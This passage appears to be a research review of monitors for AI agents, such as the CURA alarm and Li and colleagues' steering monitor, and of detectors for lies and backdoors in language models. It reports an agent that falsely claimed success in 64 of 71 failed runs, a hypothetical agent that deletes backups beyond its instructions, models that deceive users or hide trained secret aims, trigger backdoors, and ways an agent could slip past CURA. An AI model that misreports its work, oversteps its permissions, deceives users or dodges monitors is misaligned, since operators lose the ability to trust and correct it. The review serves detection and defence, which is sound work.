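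The researchers wanted to know when an operator should interrupt an agent to correct it, which they call steering. They tried four kinds of correction, including advice based on notes about earlier failures and a next action chosen by a stronger model. In each of 1,864 runs, they applied each kind at every step except the last, let the agent continue to the end, and recorded how the final score changed. This took about 82,000 reruns.

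Uncertainty moderately predicted whether a run would fail. On AppWorld, a classifier using all fourteen uncertainty measures separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But the measures were poor at showing which steps to correct. P(True) was the most consistent guide to the steps where a correction helped, although it was among the weakest detectors of Gemma's failed runs. Its ranking of the steps in a run typically had a correlation of only 0.15 with their ranking by the actual benefit of correcting them.

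Finding the agent's mistake would not have solved this, because in runs that a correction could rescue, the first wrong step tended to come in the last third, while corrections helped most in the middle.

No family of measures was reliable across all twelve settings (two agents, three benchmarks, and correction either during the run or by rolling back afterwards). Self-evaluation, the family that includes P(True), worked best in nine of them. Stated confidence was worse. Gemma gave a confidence of 1.0 at 86% of its steps, and no threshold can separate the good steps from the bad ones when they all have the same score.

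Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor on all fourteen measures to predict how much a correction would help at each step. It intervenes only when the predicted benefit exceeds a threshold, which they set to limit how many successful runs it disturbs. The monitor raised scores in all twelve settings, by 7.8 points on average, and beat the strongest of five earlier methods in eleven of them. Monitors trained the same way on token probabilities alone fell 2.7 points short of the best monitor on average, while the one using all fourteen measures was never more than 1.2 points behind it. The main benefit of combining measures is that the operator doesn't have to guess which one will work.

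The gains varied widely across settings. Nearly half of the total came from Qwen on ALFWorld, where the monitor added 26 points with rollback and 19 during the run. The other ten settings averaged 4.9 points. Even on ALFWorld, much of the gain came from correcting runs at all, rather than from choosing which ones to correct. Correcting every run once, whatever its uncertainty, raised Qwen's success rate from 52.5% to 69.0%, compared with 71.1% for the monitor during the run. The choice mattered more on AppWorld, where correcting every run lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points, while the monitor raised it by about one.

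The method also takes a lot of setup because it needs token probabilities and a new set of reruns for each agent, benchmark and kind of correction.

### Watching what the agent does

An alarm can also use only the model's behaviour, without its probabilities. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) presents such an alarm for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The main agent in the study, based on Qwen3.7-plus, completed 290 of 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work, and failed the other 71.

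In 64 of the 71 failures, the agent reported success. It never used its command for declaring failure. This was partly because its instructions reserved that command for unrecoverable errors and told the agent not to question an earlier check of whether the task was possible. On four impossible tasks that the check had missed, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible, then deferred to the check. Its claims of success also became less accurate as runs got longer, falling from 88% correct within ten steps to 41% after fifty.

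CURA computes six signals at each step:

- how often the agent's recent reasoning contains phrases such as "not working" or "different approach"
- how unusual the step is in duration, length and effect on the screen, compared with similar actions in successful runs
- how badly a simple model of successful runs predicts the next screen
- how many tokens the agent produces
- how it spreads its time over different screens
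- how new those screens are

It puts the signals on a common scale and adds them up to a score Sₜ, which is higher when the run looks more like a failure. It then accumulates the scores with CUSUM, a method that dates from 1954:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5)

If W starts at zero, successive scores of 1.5, 2, −1 and 3 bring it to 1, 2.5, 1 and 3.5. The effect of a single odd step fades, but a long run of odd steps pushes W over the threshold and sets off the alarm.

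Kumar and colleagues chose the alarm's threshold by fixed-sequence testing on successful runs. This guarantees, with 95% confidence, a limit on the share of successful runs that set off the alarm. The method requires no examples of failure, but it doesn't guarantee how many failures the alarm will catch.

| Certified limit on false alarms | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs caught | Median steps between alarm and end of run |
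| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

At the 10% limit, the alarm flagged 30 failed runs and 19 successful ones. Of the 312 runs it did not flag, 41 (13%) failed, compared with 20% of all runs, so the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that a run went well.

CURA caught 41% of failures at the 10% false-alarm limit when the researchers measured false alarms on successful runs kept out of the calibration. Alarms that only counted steps or tokens caught 34%, a difference of about five runs. At the 5% limit, counting tokens did slightly better than CURA. Much of the warning therefore comes from failing runs taking longer.

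Kumar and colleagues compared behavioural signals with confidence in a small open agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, whose token probabilities they could read. The agent reported completing 214 tasks, and 118 of those reports were false. The best token-probability score separated false reports from true ones with an AUROC of 0.687, lower than several signals based on behaviour alone. One likely reason is that token probabilities reflect the model's confidence in its next click, which can be high even when the agent has repeatedly made the same click without effect.

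CURA misses failures that happen quickly and smoothly. It caught 17 of 28 failures in tasks involving several applications, but only 2 of 9 in the browser and none of the 5 in document editing and media playback. It also needs recalibration for each agent. When the researchers gave the main agent a stronger planning model and kept the old threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled.

### Detecting failure in robots

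A second comparison between token probabilities and other signals comes from robotics. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, and outputs the robot's movements. One such model, OpenVLA, produces movements as tokens, so each movement has a probability. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) used these probabilities to predict failure in simulated household tasks. The token-based scores reached a balanced accuracy of 0.49 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs flagged and the share of successful runs not flagged.

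The wording problem also applies to robot movements. A robot can often reach for a cup along several equally good paths, which lowers the probability of each movement without making failure more likely. The robot can also drop the cup even when its confidence in the grip is high.

Park and colleagues did much better with a probe, in this case a small network that outputs a failure score sₜ at each step. They had only one label per run, so they trained it on pairs of one failed and one successful run, with a loss of

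max(0, m − (highest sₜ in the failed run) + (highest sₜ in the successful run))

The loss is zero once the worst moment of the failed run scores higher than the worst moment of the successful run by at least the margin m. The network can therefore learn to find the bad moment without anyone labeling it. A second term pushes scores after the sharpest rise above those before it.

On OpenVLA, this detector reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the kinds of tasks used in training and 0.83 on new ones. On a real robot arm running a different model, it reached 0.91 to 0.97, but on new tasks in a second simulated benchmark it reached only 0.71. As with CURA, the researchers set the alarm threshold using successful runs, and a stricter limit on false alarms delayed the alarm. The delay matters more for a robot than for an office agent, because the robot may already have dropped a plate by the time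 the alarm sounds.

### What a false alarm costs

A low false-alarm rate per step can add up to a high one over a long task. If each correct step has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and steps are independent, Theron calculates that 77% of runs get through five steps without one. Over 50 steps, only 8% do. For 90% of correct 50-step runs to finish without a false alarm, the rate per step would have to be about 0.2%. CURA and the robot detector avoid this problem by limiting false alarms per run rather than per step.

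False alarms can also cause harm. Theron replaced the models' stated confidence with either 95% or 10% partway through a solution and let them continue. Seeing 10% made the models more likely to recover after a wrong step, but it led some of them to abandon sound reasoning after a correct one.

| Model | Right answers after a wrong step (95% → 10% inserted) | Right answers after a correct step (95% → 10% inserted) | Break-even precision |
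| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% | 45% |

The last column is the share of alarms that must be correct for the alarms to help on balance. If a correct alarm gains G and a false one loses H, that share is H/(G + H). For Llama it is 13.0/(10.2 + 13.0), or 56%.

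The share of alarms that are right depends on how often the agent fails. At the 10% limit, the agent failed a fifth of its tasks and 61% of CURA's alarms were right. If an agent failed only 2% of its tasks, and the alarm caught the same share of failures with the same false-alarm rate, only 12% of the alarms would be right. Operators of a more reliable agent therefore need a much lower false-alarm rate.

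The damage also depends on what happens after the alarm. In Li and colleagues' experiments, every kind of correction lowered the score when applied at a random step of a successful AppWorld run, by up to 14 points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen. Kumar and colleagues calculated that stopping the agent at every alarm would cut completed tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%, because the alarm flagged about 10% of successful runs. When they instead had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, advise the agent after an alarm, completed tasks rose to 84.5%. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because they reran nearly every failed task but only the successful ones that the alarm had flagged. This left more opportunities for a failure to become a success by luck than the reverse.

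An operator could interrupt an agent only for actions that can't be undone. By Chow's rule, an agent should need far more confidence to delete a database than to open a file. CURA doesn't distinguish between reversible and irreversible actions, and its 31 steps of warning are measured to the end of the task, so the agent may have done the damage before the alarm.

### An agent that is sure of itself and exceeds its instructions

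Suppose an operator asks an agent to free up disk space by deleting temporary files, and the agent also deletes a colleague's old backups. The agent knows the right command, which works and frees plenty of space. If the agent had stated 99% confidence that the command would work, it would have been well calibrated. But that confidence gives no information about whether the operator allowed it to delete the backups.

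The other signals would probably give no warning either. The run is short, nothing repeats, and the agent has no reason to write "not working". None of the four studies tested an agent like this, but Kumar and colleagues describe a similar case. Their agent planned a set of edits to a document based on wrong assumptions about the required style, then carried them out smoothly. The result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. With the right content in the plan, the same agent scored 0.99. Nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs.

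The way these monitors learn makes the problem worse. CURA learns what is normal from successful runs, and a run is successful if the final result passes the benchmark's check. A run in which the agent oversteps its instructions but gets the right result therefore counts as normal. Kumar and colleagues report a harmless case in which a run got full marks even though one part of their system broke its instructions. That part was told to check whether the task was possible and never to modify anything, but it left a temporary file on the desktop and an application open.

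Uncertainty could still help if the agent is unsure what its instructions cover. "Clean up the disk" may or may not include deleting backups, and an agent that recognized this ambiguity could ask. To measure this uncertainty, the operator would have to ask the model directly, for instance by having it judge before each deletion whether the instructions allow it. But an agent that firmly and wrongly believes it has permission would answer with high confidence, much like a model that has learned an outdated drug dose.

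An alarm might also go off if the agent met an obstacle, such as a folder it had no right to open, and started looking for a way around it. "Another way" is one of the phrases CURA looks for. But the alarm would be reacting to the agent's difficulty, and an agent with an administrator's password would have none. An agent that was trying to avoid detection could also keep its runs short and leave out the telltale phrases, and Kumar and colleagues make no claim that CURA would catch it. (Whether confidence can expose deliberate deception is a separate question.)

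Another proposed tool, meant for plans that rest on wrong beliefs, would examine the plan itself and separate the changes supported by evidence from those that rest only on the agent's assumptions. Permissions are simpler to enforce. If the agent's account can't delete backups, or a person has to approve each deletion, the limit holds however confident the agent is.

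## Can confidence reveal that a model is deceiving its user?

A firm answer paired with a low estimate of its truth could be a sign of deception, because a speaker who lies doesn't believe the answer, unlike one who makes an honest error. Suppose one model has learned an outdated drug dose. A second has learned the current dose, but a company with old stock to sell has instructed it to give the outdated one. Both models give the user the same wrong number. The first will usually report high confidence in it. If the second also had to state candidly how likely its answer was to be true, its estimate would be low.

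### Two questions about one answer

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, tested this idea by having models rate each of their answers twice. Reported belief, b, is how likely a model says its own answer is to be true. Commitment, c, is how firmly it says it could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not the answer is true. Each rating has ten categories, which for belief run from "almost certainly incorrect" to "almost certainly correct". The researchers converted these to numbers from 0.05 to 0.95 and took the difference:

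Γ = c − b

In one scenario, Qwen3-32B played a salesperson who had to convince customers that a counterfeit luxury item was authentic. It proposed a description that suggested luxury without naming a brand. It rated its commitment at 0.75 and its belief at 0.05, a gap of 0.70. If asked a single question about its confidence, the model could have given either number or one in between.

The scenario comes from DeceptionBench, a benchmark that pressures models to mislead someone. The researchers used 300 of its scenarios, 334 MASK items covering known facts and requests for disinformation, and 100 two-option ethical dilemmas from ThoughtCrime. They ran three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash) under five system prompts. In the neutral prompt, they asked for an answer, and in the persuasive prompt, they asked for a correct answer delivered persuasively. In the other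 three, they asked for a factually incorrect answer that was stated plainly, made to look honest, or made to look honest and delivered with maximum certainty.

Another language model, GPT-5-Nano, judged which answers were deceptive. It read the question, the model's written reasoning, the answer without its two ratings, and a reference answer. It was instructed to label an answer deceptive only if there was evidence of an attempt to mislead someone, so honest errors and openly unethical advice did not count. Human annotators agreed with 94% of its "deceptive" labels, and it found 89% of the answers they considered deceptive. Three other language models agreed with it on only 70% to 82% of a sample of 600 answers, so the borderline labels are uncertain.

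### Deception that the prompt did not request

Under the neutral and persuasive prompts, GPT-5-Nano labelled almost no ThoughtCrime answers as deceptive. On DeceptionBench, it labelled 47% of Qwen's answers and over half of GLM's as deceptive. On MASK, it labelled about 28% of Qwen's and about 20% of GLM's as deceptive. The table gives the average ratings under the neutral prompt.

| Model and benchmark | Commitment, other answers | Belief, other answers | Commitment, deceptive answers | Belief, deceptive answers |
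| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.26 |

Both ratings were lower for deceptive answers, but belief fell much further. Commitment was higher than belief for deceptive answers and lower than belief for other answers. DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers added later, showed the same reversal.

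The next table gives each signal's AUROC, which measures how well it separated deceptive answers from the others. The paper describes these figures as covering both prompts, but the case counts match those for the neutral prompt alone.

| Signal | Qwen, DeceptionBench | Qwen, MASK | GLM, DeceptionBench | GLM, MASK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low reported belief | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.716 | 0.825 |
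| Low commitment | 0.732 | 0.723 | 0.558 | 0.649 |
| Large gap | 0.756 | 0.823 | 0.705 | 0.819 |
| Low P(True) | 0.710 | 0.856 | 0.643 | 0.642 |
| Low average token probability | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.522 | 0.737 |

Reported belief was the best signal of deception in every column of the table, and measuring it requires only text access to the model. Deceptive answers are distinguished by a gap between the model's commitment and its reported belief, but subtracting belief from commitment gave a worse signal than reported belief alone.

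Low belief was a weaker signal of deception in GPT-OSS, with an AUROC of 0.600 on DeceptionBench and 0.677 on MASK. These figures are based on only 27 and 24 deceptive answers, respectively, so they could be much too high or too low. On DeceptionBench, GPT-OSS's average belief was 0.78 for deceptive answers and 0.76 for the others.

GLM may have scored lower on DeceptionBench because an answer can mislead without stating anything false. For example, a model could write an advertisement that leaves a false impression using only true sentences, and then fairly rate it as factually correct. GPT-5-Nano was instructed to count such answers as deceptive, but the belief question covered only factual correctness.

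The deception labels also depend on the written reasoning that precedes the belief rating. Asked for a blog post claiming that birds are surveillance drones, GPT-OSS noted in its reasoning that the claim was false and picked the lowest belief category there. GPT-5-Nano, which assigned the labels, read that reasoning. Its instructions told it not to infer deception from low confidence alone, but a model that reasons openly about a falsehood is likely to get both a "deceptive" label and a low belief rating. GPT-5-Nano might well miss deception that leaves no trace in the reasoning, so these AUROCs don't show how well belief ratings would detect it.

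A second test partly addresses this concern. Asad and colleagues started a fresh conversation, showed the model the question and its final answer without the reasoning or the original instructions, and asked for the belief rating again. Among answers given under the neutral prompt, Qwen and GLM gave the deceptive ones average ratings of 0.16 to 0.56 and the others 0.77 to 0.81. The low ratings therefore don't depend on the model rereading its own reasoning. But in this version the model is fact-checking an answer, so it would also give a low rating to an honest mistake that it noticed while checking.

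### Where the 0.99 comes from

The abstract gives detection scores of up to 0.99 for deception that the prompt requested. The researchers got that figure by pooling the answers from all five prompts, which can inflate the result. Suppose an honest prompt produces 100 answers, 2 of them deceptive, and a falsehood prompt produces another 100, 98 of them deceptive. The model reports a belief of 0.9 for every answer under the first prompt and 0.05 for every answer under the second. All the scores within each prompt are tied, so AUROC is 0.5 for each prompt. For the 200 answers together, AUROC is 0.98.

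ThoughtCrime comes close to this example, because nearly all its deceptive answers came from the three prompts that requested falsehoods. GPT-OSS's score of 0.99 is from that benchmark. The prompts also affected reported belief directly. When told to give false answers to MASK items with maximum certainty, Qwen reported an average belief of 0.06 in the answers that GPT-5-Nano labelled deceptive and 0.10 in the others. It is unsurprising that a model would rate an answer as incorrect after following an instruction to answer incorrectly. The researchers warn that the pooled scores partly measure which prompt produced the answer.

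On ThoughtCrime, the maximum-certainty prompt raised Qwen's average commitment in deceptive answers to 0.85, from 0.44 with the prompt that only asked for an honest appearance, while belief stayed below 0.1. This doesn't show that belief is hard to inflate, because the prompt told the model to report the highest confidence category it could justify, and the answer form labeled commitment "Confidence" and belief "Truth Confidence." A model that took the instruction literally would have raised only its commitment. The experiment didn't test a prompt that told the model to overstate its belief.

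### What the user sees

Users normally see a model's answer but not its belief rating, so a misleading answer stated firmly may persuade them. Student volunteers compared pairs of deceptive answers to the same prompt and judged which was more likely to influence their own thinking or decision. They chose the answer with higher commitment in 37 of 47 comparisons, which the paper reports as 78%. This count excludes 13 comparisons in which commitment was equal and 4 in which the student found both answers equally convincing. With so few comparisons, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 89%.

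The students never saw the commitment ratings, so they must have chosen based on something in the text. Each pair consisted of one answer from the original Qwen and one from a version with extra training, which could differ in tone, length or argument. The result therefore shows that answers with higher commitment tend to be more persuasive, but not that commitment makes them persuasive.

The extra training used about 22,600 ethical scenarios and taught Qwen to choose the unethical option in each. The examples contained no confidence ratings or instructions to deceive. Under the neutral prompt, the trained model's commitment rose by about 0.1 on both DeceptionBench and MASK, while its average belief hardly changed. On DeceptionBench items where both the original and trained models gave deceptive answers, the share of answers with a commitment of at least 0.85 rose from 5% to 40%. Training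 can therefore make a model more ready to defend its deceptive answers without making it rate them as true.

The trained model could also still recognize deception. When shown its own deceptive answers to DeceptionBench scenarios, it labeled 99% of them deceptive, up from 95% before training. But when it had to choose between a deceptive and a non-deceptive answer of its own, it predicted that it would give the deceptive one 74% of the time, up from 31%.

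### What else produces a low belief

A model's reported belief, like any confidence it states in words, may not match what produced its answer. Asad and colleagues looked for a closer link inside Qwen and GPT-OSS by training a probe on activations recorded while the models judged whether a given answer was deceptive. The probe separated deceptive answers from others with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. It did no better than randomly chosen directions when applied to activations recorded while the models were writing their answers. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the models recognized the deception as they wrote, though the test was not very sensitive and could have missed it. The low belief ratings could come from an assessment that the models made only when asked.

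A model can also have low belief in an honest guess. If a user insists on a birthday for a little-known painter, a well-calibrated model might give its best guess and assign it a belief of 0.05. Most of the models in Kalai and colleagues' tests answered obscure questions instead of abstaining. On questions like these, an alarm for low belief would mostly catch honest guesses. Asad and colleagues' benchmarks consist largely of well-known facts and role-play, where honest guesses are probably much rarer, so the AUROCs they report may be higher than the same alarm would achieve on a general-purpose chatbot.

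Commitment might help distinguish guesses from lies. A model that is candidly guessing should report that it can't defend its answer, so its belief and commitment ratings would both be low, while a deceptive answer might combine low belief with higher commitment. The gap between the two ratings did worse than belief alone on these benchmarks, but the benchmarks contained few guesses to rule out. The study did not test the gap on a mixture of guesses and lies.

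A model can also report low belief in an answer that isn't deceptive. In one dilemma, a doctor can save either a renowned scientist or a convicted criminal. Under the maximum-certainty prompt, Qwen chose the scientist and argued openly that the research could save millions. GPT-5-Nano did not label this deceptive. Qwen rated its commitment at 0.75 and its belief at 0.05, the same as for the counterfeit. It isn't clear what "factually correct" means for a moral choice, and Qwen seems to have used the belief rating to mark the option it had been told was wrong.

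### False answers with high belief

The researchers also tested the opposite case, in which training had taught a model to give false answers. They used published versions of open models that answer true-or-false questions correctly unless the user's message contains an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, answered 97% of questions correctly when the message contained no female name and 6% when it did.

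Six of the twelve combinations of model and trigger worked well enough to analyse. The table shows average belief in the false answers and how well low belief separated those answers from correct ones given without the trigger.

| Model | Trigger | Belief in false answers | AUROC of low belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | Female name | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Morning timestamp | 0.60 | 0.81 |
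| Llama 3.3 70B | Informal greeting | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Morning timestamp | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Female name | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Informal greeting | 0.45 | 0.85 |

For Qwen with the female name, the score was close to chance, and its commitment and token probabilities were no more useful. In four of the other combinations, low belief was still a fair signal, but some of the averages combine false answers with very high and very low belief. Llama with the greeting trigger gave 47% of its false answers a belief of at least 0.85, so the rest must have averaged below 0.3. An alarm set off by low belief would catch many of the low-belief answers but miss almost all of the high-belief ones.

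It's doubtful that these false answers are lies. GPT-5-Nano labelled only 11% to 25% of them deceptive, and the models' reasoning usually treated them as correct. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, raise the same doubt about this family of models. The developers tested the models on triggers that had not appeared in training, to rule out memorization. But the new triggers belonged to the same families as the old ones, so a model could have learned a rule that connects any female name with the wrong answer, without any belief that the answer is false. In that case a high reported belief is not a missed lie. The operator still gets wrong answers with no warning from the belief rating. (Finding the hidden trigger itself takes other methods.)

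### Asking about something else

A model trying to deceive its user could overstate its confidence. For *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to lie and then asked it, "Did you just lie?" It never admitted to lying in response to this question, and it stood by its lies in more than 80% of cases when they asked it various follow-up questions.

One lie detector follows a suspect answer with 48 fixed yes-or-no questions about other things, each asked in a separate copy of the conversation. Some concern lying, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie. Others are factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and some are nonsense or in an invented language. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, turns the 48 replies into a probability that the earlier answer was a lie. The researchers trained it on 1,792 lies and honest answers from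 GPT-3.5, counting a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt.

The detector separated GPT-3.5's lies from its honest answers almost perfectly, even on new topics. It was weaker when the prompt gave the model a motive to lie instead of an instruction, such as by casting it as a pet-shop salesperson with unhealthy dogs to sell. Across such scenarios, AUROC was 0.76. When the user suggested a wrong answer and the model agreed, AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than chance. It rose to 0.74 when the detector used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the replies. Without retraining, the detector also worked on most of the LLaMA models that the researchers had trained to lie, but it scored only 0.46 on one of them.

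This method may handle honest errors better than reported belief does. When researchers replaced the correct answers of truthful models with wrong ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. The test is somewhat artificial because the models didn't make these errors themselves. The detector's output also closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next replies. It seems to pick up a general tendency to lie, and it can miss a model that lies once and then answers honestly.

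### Models trained to keep a secret

In most of the cases so far, a prompt led the model to lie. A more worrying case is a model that acquired an aim in training and conceals it. Cooney and colleagues at the AI Security Institute built 13 such models from two versions of Qwen. One type assumes the user is female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is a woman and writes the feminine "allée". When asked for the user's gender, it reasons that it should deny knowing and replies that it has no information about it.

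There is more reason to say that these models lie than that most others do, because their reasoning includes a belief that their answer contradicts. The researchers discarded answers where the reasoning didn't include that belief. They also compared the detectors' performance on these lies with their performance on ordinary prompted lies. The table gives medians for three detectors. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged.

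| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The probe on the answer kept an AUROC of 0.75 while its balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, so part of the problem was the threshold. Cooney and colleagues had set it so that 1% of ordinary answers would trigger an alarm, and that cutoff worked poorly on the new cases. The threshold also mattered when they tried to replicate earlier work. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported in 2025 that this kind of probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues got 73% after correcting an apparent error in how the released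 code set the threshold.

Training was only one reason for the drop. The first two detectors also did poorly when a model was prompted, rather than trained, to keep the same secret about gender, so they seem to struggle with this kind of lie in either case. Only the "did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85. The evidence that training itself hid the signal therefore comes mainly from that probe.

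A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the model's reasoning as well as its answer and scored 0.82 on the trained models. But the researchers had kept only lies where the model's reasoning revealed what it believed, which favours a detector that reads the reasoning. This selection is hard to avoid, because proving that a model believes something other than what it says is a form of lie detection.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) later reported a more encouraging result. It applied a new probe to the same seven types of secret-keeping model and found a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe. The new probe was trained on much broader data, about 163,000 transcripts from 28 families of examples, while the earlier one was trained on questions about which country a city is in. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the new test used only one of the two Qwen versions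 and the new probe also covered the reasoning, which in these cases shows the hidden aim. Still, the result suggests that the earlier detectors were weak partly because of how they were trained.

None of these detectors uses the model's own rating of how likely its answer is to be true. Asad and colleagues' method may do better or worse on models like these, and they did not test it on models trained to manipulate their belief ratings.

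### If one answer in a hundred is deceptive

Qwen deceived in almost half of the DeceptionBench scenarios because the benchmark's designers wrote them to provoke it. In normal use deception is presumably much rarer, so, as with alarms for failing agents, a smaller share of the alarms would be right. Suppose that 1% of answers are deceptive, and that a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Among 10,000 answers, 100 are deceptive and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 others. The share of alarms that are right is

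80 / (80 + 990) ≈ 0.075

or about 7%. If 47% of answers were deceptive, as on DeceptionBench, 88% of the same detector's alarms would be right.

The detector in this example also performs better than the best result for reported belief in unrequested deception, an AUROC of 0.884. If the scores of deceptive and other answers followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would catch about two-thirds of deceptive answers at a 10% false-alarm rate. If 1% of answers are deceptive and a detector catches 80% of them, it can wrongly flag only about 0.8% of the other answers if half of its alarms are to be right.

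When only 7% of flagged answers are deceptive, a flag is not enough to accuse a model of lying, but it can help reviewers decide what to examine. Reviewers who read the 1,070 flagged answers would find 80 deceptive ones, compared with about 11 if they read the same number at random. Cooney and colleagues think current detectors could plausibly be used this way, as one auditing tool among several. They think the detectors are far from supporting confident claims about what a model believes, such as a claim that there is less than a 5% chance that it believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control.

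A second check on the flagged answers would help if its errors were independent of the first check's errors. With the same error rates, it would still flag 64 of the 80 deceptive answers and 99 of the 990 others, so 39% of the answers still flagged would be deceptive. Asking for reported belief again in a fresh conversation would not be an independent check, because an honest guess would probably get a low rating both times. Looking up the answer in a reliable source would clear the guesses that were correct. For wrong guesses, the reviewer would still need evidence that the model could have answered correctly, such as a correct answer to the same question under an ordinary prompt.

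## Can unusual confidence reveal that a model has been tampered with?

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that an attacker chose, such as a rare word or a small sticker. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction, learned in training, to do what the attacker wants when the trigger appears. An attacker can plant one by adding altered examples to the training data. Ordinary tests rarely find it, because the testers don't know the trigger and are unlikely to include it by chance.

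Asking a tampered model to rate its confidence in an answer may not reveal the tampering. Some of the triggered models in the last section gave false answers and rated them as almost certainly true. But attackers usually want a trigger to work every time, whatever else the input contains, and training a model to respond that reliably can make its confidence noticeably high.

### Triggers in images

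In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) give the example of a face-recognition system that identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of black-rimmed glasses as a person with access to sensitive information. In a simpler experiment, they added a small square to 600 training images of handwritten digits and labelled them all as 7. The trained network still read 98.9% of ordinary digits correctly, about as many as a clean network, but it read 99.9% of the digits with the square as 7.

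STRIP tests each incoming image by blending it with up to 100 other images. If the image is an ordinary 8, blending it with a 3 or a 5 makes it hard to read, so the network spreads its probability over several digits. If the image contains the square, the network still outputs 7 with near certainty. STRIP computes the entropy of the network's output for each blend, using logarithms to base 2, and takes the average. A blend with a probability of 0.5 on each of two digits has an entropy of 1. A blend with 0.999 on one digit and 0.001 on another has an entropy of about 0.01. An unusually low average sets off the alarm. (The average measures how certain the network is about each blend, not whether all the blends get the same answer, but a working trigger produces both.)

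The operator needs only clean images to set the threshold. They compute the average entropy for each image in a sample, fit a bell curve to the results and choose the value that 1% of clean images would fall below. At that setting, STRIP missed none of the triggered images in four of the five combinations of image set and trigger. In the fifth, digits with the square, it missed 1.85%, although the paper says the miss rate always stayed below 1%. For a network that recognizes traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and they added about 6 milliseconds to a classification that otherwise took under 5.

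STRIP relies on the trigger working for any image. Gao and colleagues also built a network in which the trigger caused airplanes, cats and five other classes to be labeled as horses but usually didn't change the labels of ships and trucks. They concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against this kind of trigger unless the defender already has some triggered images to compare. An attacker who knows about STRIP could instead train the network to be less certain when the trigger is present. Gao and colleagues report that STRIP withstood the one version of this attack they tried.

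### Language models that repeat a fixed sentence

A backdoor in a language model often makes it produce a particular sentence, such as a command that downloads and runs a malicious program. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that backdoored models produce such sentences with extremely high token probabilities from beginning to end, a pattern the paper calls sequence lock.

They attribute it to repetition. Suppose an attacker alters 10% of 10,000 training examples and the developer trains the model on all of them three times. The model trains on the attacker's sentence 3,000 times but on each ordinary answer only three times. An ordinary answer also has points where several words would fit, and the probability of the most likely token drops at those points. The attacker's sentence has no such points because its continuation was always the same in training.

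ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens for which the model's highest probability is above 0.99. If the count exceeds ten, ConfGuard stops the answer and flags it. The check requires no second model and added about 0.02 seconds to an answer that took 5.4 seconds.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained backdoors into the models using five triggers: rare words, an unusual sentence structure, and the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry. The table gives averages over the five triggers. SIQA and CommonsenseQA are sets of multiple-choice questions, and UltraChat contains ordinary chatbot conversations.

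| Model | Triggered answers caught | False alarms, SIQA | False alarms, UltraChat | False alarms, CommonsenseQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97–99% | 1.7% | 5.3% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 98–100% | 9.4% | 3.8% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94–100% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 18.6% |

False-alarm rates varied widely around the averages. Qwen's rate on CommonsenseQA ranged from 3% to 25% depending on the backdoor, and DeepSeek's rate on SIQA reached 28% with the rare-word trigger.

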